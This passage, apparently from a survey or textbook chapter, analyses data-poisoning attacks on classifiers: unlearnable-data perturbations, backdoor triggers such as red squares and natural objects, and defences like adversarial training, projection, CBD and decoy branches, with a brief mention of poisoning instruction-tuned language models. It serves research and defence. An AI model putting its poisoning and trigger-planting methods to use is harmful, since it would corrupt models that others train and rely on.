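Feng and colleagues had a defensive use in mind, for an organisation that has to release data for review but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. Most later work has a similar aim, but the data belongs to private individuals. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a company that collected more than three billion face images without consent. If people altered their photographs before posting them, the photographs would look normal but be "unlearnable". They would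 be using the same formula as an attacker, but to protect their own data.

How much of the data must be altered depends on the aim. Yu and colleagues altered 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and a network trained on the whole set still reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for one trained on only the clean 10%. The altered images added little, as owners trying to keep their data from being useful would want, but the alteration would have failed as an attempt to ruin the model.

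Protecting a few people completely is easier. Yu and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575. The network recognised those 50 in 13.6% of their test photographs and everyone else in more than 80%.

Protection is harder than sabotage in one respect, because it has to work against more than one training run. A photograph cannot be changed once it is published, so its protection has to withstand every method invented later. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, give this as a reason to doubt that the approach will find real use.

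### The label as the cause of the cue

In the simplest delusive attack, each class has its own faint pattern, which the attacker adds to every training picture of that class. The causal graph is

$$\text{label}\rightarrow\text{pattern}\rightarrow\text{image}\leftarrow\text{object}$$

together with the usual link between object and label. The pattern is an effect of the label, like the fence around a herd of cows. With ten equally common classes, the probability of a cow given the cow pattern is 1 in the training data. The probability given *do*(cow pattern) is 0.1, since adding the pattern to a random picture doesn't change the animal.

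In the two-region example, grass and cows were correlated because region influenced both. Several remedies for that kind of correlation don't work on the altered data. There is no variable like region to adjust for. A method also can't give more weight to exceptions, as it can with the few waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, because every cow image in the altered data has the cow pattern.

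Veitch and colleagues' condition for this causal direction, that a classifier's predictions be independent of the cue within each label, does not help either. The cue never varies within a label, so every classifier meets the condition, including one that uses only the cue.

More elaborate attacks compute a separate pattern for each image, which adds an arrow from object to pattern in the causal graph. In the attack by Feng and colleagues, the generator takes only the image as input, so the pattern carries information about the label only through the image.

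Unlike in the case of grass, the defender knows that the cue must be small, because the attacker wants to escape notice.

### Why adversarial training limits the damage

Tao and colleagues used this knowledge to derive a guarantee. They measure the distance between two datasets with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest $r$ for which one dataset can be turned into the other by moving each example at most $r$. They set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so the attacker cannot change labels. A delusive attack then means choosing the most harmful distribution $\hat D$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean distribution $D$.

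Distance works both ways, so the clean distribution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one. Let the natural risk $R_{\text{nat}}$ be a classifier's average loss on the data as they are, and let the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$ be the worst-case average that adversarial training minimises. Then, for any classifier $f$,

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\ \le\ \max_{D'\,\text{within}\ \varepsilon\ \text{of}\ \hat D}R_{\text{nat}}(f,D')\ =\ R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D)$$

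The original picture of the cow lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one, so the loss on the original cannot exceed the maximum loss within $\varepsilon$ of the altered picture. The defender can lower this maximum without any clean data.

The guarantee covers every attack within the defender's budget, including attacks not yet devised, but the defender has to guess the attacker's budget and set their own at least as large. If the adversarial risk stays high, the bound holds but is not useful. The bound also compares distributions, so a classifier trained on a finite sample still has to generalise, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

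### A model with 5,000 weak features

Tao and colleagues also analysed a simple case that can be solved exactly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature has mean $y$, and each of $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. The features vary independently around these means with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker may shift any feature by $2\eta$. For example, $\sigma$ could be 1, $\eta$ 0.01 and $d$ 5,000.

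The most accurate classifier for clean data weights each feature by its average. Its score in favour of the correct label then averages 1 + 5,000 × 0.01² = 1.5, with a standard deviation of √1.5. The average score is therefore 1.22 standard deviations above zero, which gives 89.0% accuracy.

If the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label, each feature's average for the positive class becomes −0.01, and the best classifier for the altered data gives these features negative weights. On clean data, the strong feature still contributes 1 to the average score, but the weak features together contribute −0.5, so accuracy falls to Φ(0.5/√1.5), or 65.8%. Accuracy would be 50% with 10,000 weak features and 28% with 20,000.

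The attacker can also do harm by shifting the weak features toward the correct class. Their averages rise to 0.03, and the classifier gives them three times the optimal weight. They still favor the correct class on clean data, but the extra weight adds too much noise, and accuracy is Φ(2.5/√5.5), or 85.7%.

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 helps in both cases, for different reasons. An adversary can push a reversed feature from −0.01 past zero, so no weight on it is safe, and the classifier uses the strong feature alone. In the other case the adversary subtracts 0.02 from 0.03, which leaves the true value of 0.01. These are the accuracies on clean data, from the formulas of Tao and colleagues:

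| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak features strengthened | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Weak features reversed | 65.8% | 84.1% |

In the same example, standard training on the reversed data produces a classifier that gets 89.0% of the altered examples right, so a developer who tests it on held-out data from the same source sees nothing wrong. Its error on clean data is 34.2%, just below the bound, which is its 34.8% error under the worst shifts of 0.02.

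The weak features in this model need not be background features. They could be the fine texture of a cow's coat. A delusive attack can add a foreign feature or make a legitimate one misleading, and the latter is presumably what happened to the MNIST classifier that scored 0.25%.

### Five attacks on photographs

Tao and colleagues tried five quick ways to alter the CIFAR-10 training images, limiting the changes to an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. An ordinary network trained on clean images reached 93.0% accuracy.

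| Change to the training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation of each image towards a wrong class | 38.7% | 86.0% |
| Perturbation of each image towards its own class | 72.9% | 89.2% |
| One pattern per class, computed to suggest a wrong class | 19.1% | 88.1% |
| One pattern per class, computed to suggest that class | 19.4% | 88.0% |
| One random pattern per class | 11.6% | 87.7% |

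The first two rows resemble the model's reversed and strengthened features, and the damage follows the same order. The last row is surprising because accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, even though random patterns carry no information about any animal or vehicle and the images still contained everything a network needs to recognise them. Tao and colleagues compare the network to the conjunction learner and attribute its behaviour to simplicity bias and gradient starvation.

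Random patterns also took only about six seconds to make, compared with five days for the generator of Feng and colleagues. But they don't work on every network. When Tao and colleagues tested other network designs, DenseNet-121 reached 93.4% accuracy despite the random patterns, though the other attacks still worked on it.

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy in all five cases, but not the last few points, because it also lowers accuracy on clean data somewhat. The defender's best budget was about 0.25 to 0.4, below the attacker's 0.5, so although matching the attacker's budget is sufficient for the guarantee, it is not necessary in practice. Training on random noise instead of worst-case noise hardly helped.

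### When the defender knows where the cue is

Adversarial training works against delusive attacks because the planted pattern is faint enough to fit within the perturbation budget, although the same training often made networks rely more on image backgrounds.

Tao and colleagues tested how far a different budget could extend the method. They used Shah and colleagues' stacked images, in which a digit sits above a photograph and standard networks use only the digit. Shah and colleagues had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel, without success. That limit is too small to turn one digit into another reliably, but it is almost ten times the usual limit for small colour photographs.

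Tao and colleagues instead let the adversary change the digit freely but not the photograph. A network trained against this adversary was 91.3% accurate on ordinary test images and 91.2% when the digits were random. A network with standard training scored 99.9% and 49.1% on the same tests.

This removes a large, visible false cue, but only because someone specified which half of the image contained it. The budget provides the information that a causal graph would. For photographs of cows in fields, the budget would have to allow any change to the field and none to the cow, which requires an outline of every animal.

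### Perturbations as shortcuts

Delusive attacks optimise different objectives. Feng and colleagues maximise the loss on clean data. Error-minimising noise, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lowers the loss on the training data until the network has nothing left to learn from. Other attacks reuse ordinary adversarial perturbations. To find out why all of these attacks work, Yu and colleagues examined the perturbations without the images.

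Yu and colleagues labelled each perturbation with the class of its image and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations. It classified 100% of them correctly for four of the five attacks tested and 91.5% for the fifth. The same kind of classifier, fitted to the clean images, classified only 49.9% correctly. The perturbations from all five attacks apparently contain a cue, which Yu and colleagues compare to the grass behind a cow, that is much easier for a classifier to use than the objects in the pictures.

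A shared property could still be a side effect, so they also built perturbations to have that property from the start. They generated random points in ten well-separated clusters, one for each class, and enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. They then scaled the result down and added it to the images. Making these perturbations requires no victim network or optimisation. They reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 13.5%, a larger drop than with error-minimising noise (19.9%) but a smaller one than with adversarial perturbations (6.3%). Without the patches, the usual random cropping and flipping of training images defeated the attack.

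Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, come closer to an intervention on the causal graph. They added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and checked whether the network's answer matched the perturbation rather than the image. It did in 96.4% of cases for the perturbations they designed themselves, 88.5% for an older attack based on the neural tangent kernel, and only 18.0% for robust error-minimising noise, a variant built to survive adversarial training. Its perturbations may work only on the images they were made for, or the shortcut account may not explain them.

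### Two objections

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues accept that many of these attacks create shortcuts but reject two common conclusions.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues offer autoregressive noise as a counterexample to the claim that the perturbations have to be linearly separable. Each pixel's value in this noise is computed from its neighbours by a fixed rule that differs between classes. A linear classifier fits only 39.6% of these perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean images, yet the attack reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%. A small convolutional network, which detects local patterns, can classify the perturbations, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that perturbations need to be simple but not necessarily linear. The intervention by Liu and colleagues supports this reading, because 99.5% of the network's answers followed the perturbation when the noise was autoregressive.

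They also reject the conclusion that a network trained on such data learns nothing useful. They saved each network at every stage of its training and fitted a new last layer on 5,000 clean images, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done for natural false cues. The last column of the table gives the best result for each attack. A network with random, untrained features scores 36.0% on the same test.

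| Perturbation of CIFAR-10 | Standard training | Adversarial training | Projection | New last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, one per image | 8.0% | 85.3% | 14.7% | 70.0% |
| Autoregressive, one per image | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% | 58.7% |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 24.6% | 85.6% | 65.2% | 39.6% |
| Random, one per class | 10.0% | 86.4% | 90.4% | 66.8% |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 14.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 34.1% |

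The result varies a great deal with the type of perturbation. With adversarial perturbations, the features kept improving throughout training, probably because those perturbations consist of patterns that networks use to recognise real objects. With random or autoregressive noise, the useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and later deteriorated. With error-minimising noise, there were hardly any useful features to recover. Even 70% is well below the 94% accuracy of a network trained on clean images, and the figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best stage of training. Data owners still have reason to worry, because low accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing from the photographs.

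The projection column refers to a defence that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built directly on the shortcut account. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the altered images. Since the added pattern is the easiest thing to find, its weights come to resemble the pattern.
2. Compute the directions that these weights span, one for each class.
3. Remove those directions from every image and train an ordinary network on what remains.

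Projection takes far less computation than adversarial training and does better when all images of a class share a pattern, but it mostly fails when each image has its own. One published attack changes a single pixel in every image of a class, with no limit on the size of the change. Accuracy under this attack is 11.8% with adversarial training, because the change exceeds any reasonable budget per pixel, and 87.9% with projection.

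### Detection and budgets

Because the planted cues are easy to learn, they are also easy to detect. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, train a linear or two-layer network on a suspicious dataset and flag the dataset if the network fits more than about 70% of the examples. A linear network fits only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10.

They also prove that adding one random pattern per class makes the whole dataset, and not just the noise, linearly separable with high probability. For $N$ images with $d$ pixel values each, $C$ classes and changes of $\pm\varepsilon$, the probability is at least

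$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255, this lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. It would be informative only for images with more than 250,000 pixel values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The conclusion is still nearly true, since a linear rule classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also show that if the attacker's limit per pixel is more than four times the defender's, perturbations exist that keep the data linearly separable even during adversarial training. Together with the bound by Tao and colleagues, this leaves a gap between defenders whose budget matches the attacker's, who have a guarantee, and those with less than a quarter of it, who may have no protection.

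Robust error-minimising noise was one attempt to beat adversarial training without larger perturbations, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.1% accuracy on such data after changing some of the training settings.

### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks take less computation to make. Liu and colleagues compute their perturbations using only a linear classifier. This takes 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 15 hours for robust error-minimising noise, and the perturbations reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues argue that delusive attacks in general work by making a deep network behave like a linear one, which is too simple to recognise objects.

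The evidence for linearity is that networks trained on partly altered data are easier to fool with a one-step adversarial attack, a method that works best on nearly linear functions. This held for all eight attacks compared. But a network that relies on faint patterns would also be easier to fool, whether or not it was nearly linear, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Adversarial training still defeats the new perturbations. With a budget of 8/255, it gave 79.3% accuracy on the altered data and 80.6% on clean data. Liu and colleagues reply that it forces the unauthorised trainer to use a lot of computing time, while the data owner has to do very little. Simpler countermeasures work inconsistently. In their tests, converting images to greyscale restored accuracy to 89.2% on error-minimising noise but left it at 17.0% on their own perturbations. Strong JPEG compression,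 which discards fine detail, brought accuracy back to about 75% or more for every attack they tested.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, automate the search for such countermeasures. They first train a network on the altered images until it depends on the shortcut. They then look for combinations of up to 18 ordinary image transformations, such as shearing and blurring, that raise this network's loss as much as possible without changing the images' content much. A transformation that raises the loss has probably damaged the shortcut.

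Training on images transformed in this way still gave only about 25%. Reaching 80.0% on error-minimising noise required a further step, in which the new network repeatedly trains on whichever of several transformed copies is hardest for it. Randomly chosen transformations reached 77.3% with the same step, so the search contributed little here. On two attacks not used in the search, random choice did better.

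For data owners, pretrained models are a more serious problem than any of these defences. Most tests of delusive attacks start from a network with random parameters, but developers often start from one already trained on other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 84.1% accuracy when fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10, and between 23.2% and 82.7% on versions altered by six existing methods. Four of the six left accuracy above 60%. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The protection gradually returned as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones.

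This fits the explanation based on simplicity and availability. A pretrained network can already extract an animal's shape, so the added pattern is no longer the easiest cue to use.

Li and colleagues respond with an attack called BAIT, which repeats two steps. It first fine-tunes a pretrained network for a few steps on images with their own class's pattern. It then places another class's pattern on each image and adjusts that pattern until the network classifies the image as that other class. The resulting patterns override what the network already recognises. Within the usual limit of 8/255, they reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 21% and 28% for the four network designs tested, well above the 1% expected from guessing.

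Other work applies delusive changes beyond image classifiers. In image generation, according to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), the changes succeed if a model trained on protected pictures produces poor images or fails to imitate a particular person or style. *TextCloak* (2026) extends the idea to language models fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason. It describes an earlier method, RegText (2025), that inserts rare words typical of the task so that they correlate with the label. RegText thus deliberately creates the kind of correlation that annotators created by accident in MNLI between "not" and contradiction.

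Some researchers want guarantees for the data owner comparable to the one Tao and colleagues gave the trainer. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to a model's parameters and derives a certified upper limit on the accuracy a model can reach after training on the protected data.

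## Backdoor triggers, planted and found

Unlike a delusive attack, a backdoor attack leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. The attacker plants a false cue, called the trigger, which causes harm only when the attacker later adds it to an input.

A red square on images labelled "dog" is a background feature, like the grass behind a cow. The square can be much rarer than grass, appearing in 1% of the training images or fewer. It is also tied more consistently to a label, since every image with the square has the attacker's label, whereas some cows stand on sand. The attacker decides which inputs contain the square, while grass turns up wherever cows graze.

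The usual checks fail because of these differences. An ordinary test set contains no red squares, so neither average nor worst-group accuracy reveals the problem. Training methods that give extra weight to exceptions have none to use, as with delusive attacks, because the poisoned data contain no horse with a red square and the label "horse". Researchers measure such attacks by their success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the classifier gives the attacker's label, but a defender can calculate this rate only after finding the trigger.

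Standard training picks up such a rare cue because the relabelled images are hard to fit without it, and examples with low margins have the most influence on what a network learns. A horse relabelled "dog" with a margin of −5 has about 150 times as much influence as a real dog with a margin of 5. If an attacker stamps only real dogs and leaves their labels correct, training pushes the network less strongly towards using the square. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes attacks of this kind that also use adversarial perturbations, which can weaken the image's own evidence for its class.

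### How few images are enough

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how rare a false cue can be and still affect a classifier. They added a pattern, such as a small square in the corner or random noise over the whole picture, to a few training images of one class, the target class, without changing any labels. After training, they added the same pattern to test images. Their "spurious score" is the share of test images for which the pattern raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1.

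With the strongest noise pattern, altering three training images raised the score significantly. This held for all three datasets and both target classes, although each dataset had at least 50,000 training images. Randomly cropping and shifting the training images did not prevent the increase.

However, a rise of 0.1 does not necessarily change the classifier's answer. If the probability that a handwritten 7 is a 0 goes from 0.01 to 0.12, the image counts towards the score even though the network still classifies it correctly. Accuracy on images with the pattern fell noticeably only once about 10 to 100 training images were altered, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. Altering three images can therefore have a measurable effect without creating a reliable trigger. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in either case.

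A simplified version of the linear model that Yang and colleagues analyse shows why the effect starts so abruptly. Suppose a least-squares model should predict +1 for cows and −1 for other animals, but shape is a noisy cue and the average cow gets only 0.5. A pattern of strength $s$ appears in a fraction $p$ of the pictures, all of them cows. Otherwise the same pixels vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. Adding the pattern to a picture then raises the prediction by about

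$$0.5\times\frac{p\rho}{1+p\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the pattern is 100 times as large as the normal variation, $\rho$ is 10,000. The increase is 0.25 when one picture in 10,000 has the pattern, 0.45 when ten do and 0.50 when a hundred do. One altered picture in 10,000 produces half of the possible effect because hardly anything else in the data determines the weight on those pixels.

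The formula also suggests adding noise to all the training images as a remedy, since this raises $\sigma$ and so lowers $\rho$. In the experiments, both this noise and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the networks' reliance on the pattern with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated that reliance.

Natural scenery can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues took photographs labelled with both an object and a context, removed one context, such as autumn, from the training set, and then put back a few of those pictures from a single class, such as airplanes. In five of nine trials, ten pictures were enough to make a network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that context as that class. They also cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave any picture with a pink background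 a higher probability of showing Blair.

### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

If one pink background can do this, ordinary models may contain many usable triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for them in 56 models trained on data that nobody had tampered with. For a patch, the altered image is

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

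where the mask $m$ determines which pixels change, $\delta$ is the new pattern and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search adjusts $m$ and $\delta$ until the same patch makes the model give a chosen answer for most of a few hundred images. A penalty keeps the patch no larger than those in known attacks.

The team found 315 triggers, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard ImageNet model assign the chosen label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed 90% of a sentiment model's favourable verdicts to unfavourable ones.

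The success rate depended on the type of trigger. Across 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, patches averaged 88.3%, while slight warping of the image averaged 31.5%. "Composite" triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of an image from another class, averaged 99.95%. That figure is less alarming than it looks because if half of the picture shows an airplane, the answer "airplane" is based on a causal feature of airplanes, and a person might give the same answer.

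The search looks for any pattern that fools the model, so it does not show where the weakness comes from. To trace the source, Tao and colleagues found triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models of different designs, then tested them on five other models. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. Even the weakest changed about half of the answers on some models, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The team concluded that the dataset is the root cause and suspects that the models learn similar superficial false cues from it.

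The published version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), calls the dataset "an important factor" when discussing this experiment, though its list of findings still names dataset composition as the main cause. It adds a test with three models, each trained on a random 80% of the images. Triggers found on one model succeeded on the others between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. But any two of these training sets share about 80% of their images, and all three come from the same source.

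Neither test includes the most informative comparison, a model of the same design trained on pictures of the same classes from another source. If the triggers still worked on that model, they would exploit something about the classes, or about image networks in general, rather than a peculiarity of one dataset. Transfer between designs also has another possible explanation, since models may associate a blue patch with airplanes because airplanes fly in the sky or because they are often painted blue.

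The best of three existing tools for detecting planted triggers found only 65 of the 315 natural ones. Retraining a model on images with newly found patches worked better, cutting the success rate of patches from 95.0% to 26.9% while lowering accuracy by two points. Composite triggers still succeeded every time, as one would expect if they show real features of the target class.

### Starting from the data

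The case for blaming the dataset is stronger when researchers find the false cue there first and then predict how it will affect models. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the paper that introduced the UrbanCars dataset, identifies a watermark as a false cue for the class "carton" in ImageNet, although the watermark has nothing to do with the object. When the researchers added a transparent watermark to the validation images, models from ResNet-50 to large foundation models all shifted their predictions toward "carton".

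Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (*Statistical Adversaries*, July 2026) systematically searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and tested the remaining patterns on models.

The controls matter because such a search makes many comparisons. Testing 10,000 candidate patterns against 1,000 classes produces ten million pairs. Even if no pattern had a real link to a class, a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 pairs.

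Mandal and colleagues report that the surviving patterns changed the models' predictions in a predictable direction, had more targeted effects than general image damage, and worked on different architectures. They conclude that some vulnerabilities come from the structure of the dataset and not from the quirks of one model. Their method gives better evidence for the role of the data than a search that starts from a trained model, because the data determine in advance which answer each pattern should produce. It does not show whether each pattern is spurious, since a real feature of a class, such as a deer's antlers, would also pass a statistical test for a link to that class.

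An attacker can also use an ordinary object as a trigger. Earlier attacks with physical objects required photographing people or things together with the trigger, which is slow. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) instead looks for suitable objects in existing image collections. A good trigger appears alongside many kinds of things, as jeans, chairs and sunglasses do. The attacker gathers pictures that contain the object and changes their labels to the target class.

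The false correlation in this attack is planted, despite the word "natural" in the title. Sunglasses had no correlation with the target class until the attacker changed the labels. The attacker doesn't need to edit or stage pictures, and the trigger is something a person can wear. Such triggers are not fully reliable. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that their effect depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

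### Telling a trigger from a feature

A backdoor detector has to distinguish planted triggers from the other patterns that models use. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack, and supports this with two demonstrations on ImageNet.

In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels correct. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and nothing in the pictures proves that someone added the hats to attack the model.

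The second example used unmodified training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". The paper also mentions that antlers make models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". A detector that flags every pattern that can steer a model's answers would flag tennis balls and antlers too.

The paper then lists what existing defences assume and how each assumption can fail:

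| Assumption | When it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence makes them overlap with clean images |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned images have correct labels and do help |
| The features a model needs occur in more images than the attacker can alter | Some useful features are rare |

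The two demonstrations support different conclusions. The hat is a planted background feature, and it shows that an attack can look like a natural correlation. The tennis ball is the object that the model's label names, and that answer counts as wrong only because ImageNet allows one label per picture and the annotator chose another object. This example shows that an attacker can exploit a causal feature, but not that a false cue is indistinguishable from a real one.

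The argument also assumes the defender has only the training set, and many defenders have more. Someone who rechecks the labels will find the horses marked "dog" in the red-square attack. Someone with a trusted collection of cat pictures can compare it with the supplier's. If hats are much more common in the supplier's pictures, the defender has a reason to investigate, though the supplier may simply prefer pictures of cats in hats. Both checks rely on outside information, so they don't refute the paper's claim. They show that a defender can still have a useful detector even though the claim rules out a universal one.

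### The strongest feature

The detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* assumes instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin in favour of the given label on images with feature $\phi$, for models whose training sets contain exactly $k$ other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose the margin on images with a red square is 1.0 after training on 20 such images and 1.3 after training on 21. The strength of the red square at 20 images is the difference, 0.3. Adding one more picture of grass would change the model far less.

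To illustrate the definition, the researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed their labels to one class and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Each half contained a slightly different number of squares, so they could compare models trained on more squares with models trained on fewer. This takes more computation than an ordinary user has, so the practical detector uses an approximation that needs less. It flags the images that support the strongest feature and removes them before training. The researchers report that this works against a variety of standard attacks.

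The assumption has the advantage that an attacker can't easily violate it, because a weaker trigger is also less effective. The paper argues that if another feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and that a defence then has no reason to remove the planted one first.

But a feature's strength does not show whether it is legitimate. The paper gives a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each additional picture. A defence that removed the strongest feature could remove the only pictures of the breed. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the assumption alone isn't enough to tell whether an attack took place.

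### Training one model to absorb the trigger

Some defences train on the poisoned data without first finding the poisoned images. The causal defence by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, called CBD, starts from their graph in which the attack influences both image and label. Because they cannot observe the attack, they use a second model to stand in for it:

1. They train a first model on the poisoned data for only a few passes. Networks learn triggers quickly, so this model mainly learns the link between the trigger and the target label.
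2. They train a second model on the same data with a penalty on the mutual information between its internal representation and the first model's. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and is zero if they are independent.
3. They give less weight to images that the first model already fits well, since the attacker probably altered many of them.

The user keeps only the second model, and its quality depends on what the first one has learned. The penalty keeps the second model from using the trigger if the first has learned it, but discourages a useful feature, such as the outline of a cow, if the first has learned that instead.

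*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two models in one network. It adds a side branch of a few layers that runs from the image to the final classifier, alongside the main network. In the first passes through the data, the side branch learned the trigger better than the main network did, but was worse at recognising ordinary images. The defender deletes the branch after training.

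Even with the side branch added, the main network eventually learns the trigger too. In a test with five attacks, the average success rate was still 90.8%. Zhu and colleagues add four terms to the loss to prevent this. Two push the branches towards different internal features and different answers for the same image. The other two use a record of what each branch learned in the previous pass to keep the side branch going in the same direction and the main network away from it. With all four terms, the average success rate was 0.5%, but leaving out any one raised it to between 30% and 89%.

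The side branch also learns some easy, legitimate images, which the main network would then miss. To prevent this, the method weights the two branches' answers by their uncertainty. With $H$ for the entropy of an answer, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes, the main network's weight is

$$w_{\text{main}}=\frac{H_{\text{main}}}{H_{\text{main}}+H_{\text{side}}}$$

If the side branch classifies an easy picture confidently, with an entropy of 0.1, and the main network's entropy is 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight and has to learn the picture as well. Fixed weights worked less well against a patch trigger. Equal weights stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on clean images to 82.2%, while a fixed 90% weight for the main network kept that accuracy at 88.7% but let the attack succeed 92.3% of the time.

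Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with CBD on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, followed by the attack's success rate.

| Training data | No defence | CBD | Decoy branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 91.2% | 84.5% | 90.4% |
| Patch trigger | 90.5%, 99.9% | 87.5%, 1.1% | 89.9%, 0.0% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 90.3%, 98.6% | 87.5%, 2.0% | 89.1%, 0.0% |

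Both defences stopped these two attacks. CBD reduced accuracy most when there was no attack, probably because its first model, with no trigger to learn, learned legitimate features instead, and the penalty then kept the second model from learning them. Most owners don't know whether their data are poisoned, and those whose data are clean would lose accuracy for no benefit.

The developers of the rival method made this comparison themselves, in a setting where defences tend to look good. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Few papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Abad and colleagues also retested some of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments. The results varied widely with the dataset, the network and the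 attack, and were often well below the published claims.

Beyond CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report good results on ImageNet, with several network designs and at other poisoning rates. They expect more difficulty with triggers that carry more complex meaning, which a shallow side branch may fail to capture. A hat fits that description better than a red square does. The method also cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a legitimate simple feature, because it discards whatever is easiest to learn, which could be either depending on the data.

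### Is the trigger a confounder?

In the red-square attack, the confounder is the attack and not the square. Other triggers have different causal graphs:

| Trigger | How it comes to accompany the label | Graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red square, labels changed | The attacker adds the square and changes the label | square ← attack → label |
| Hat on cats, labels correct | The attacker picks images by their label | label → attack → hat |
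| Watermark on cartons | Possibly, many carton pictures come from the same source | watermark ← source → label |
| Tennis ball | The label names the ball | label → ball |

The attack is a confounder, as CBD assumes, only in the first graph. In that graph, the square has the same role as the metal token in the hospital X-rays.

Even in that case, backdoor adjustment is of little use. Suppose the defender has a complete record of which images the attacker altered. The formula for the square is

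$$P(\text{dog}\mid do(\text{square}))=P(\text{dog}\mid\text{square},\text{altered})\,P(\text{altered})+P(\text{dog}\mid\text{square},\text{clean})\,P(\text{clean})$$

If the attacker altered 1% of the images, the last term has 99% of the weight. But no clean image contains a red square, so the defender cannot estimate $P(\text{dog}\mid\text{square},\text{clean})$ from the data. The defender would have to assume that the square makes no difference on clean images, which is what the calculation was supposed to establish. The two-region example avoided this problem because both regions had some grass. A defender with such a record would do better to delete the altered images.

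The causal graph led Zhang, Liu and colleagues to a sensible goal, a representation that is independent of the attack. But their method reaches that goal only because networks learn triggers early, which is not part of the graph. Zhu and colleagues start from early learning alone. Their defence also reduced the success rate of an attack that adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images from 70.5% to 0%, even though no common cause links the stripes to the label.

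## Methods for removing reliance on background features

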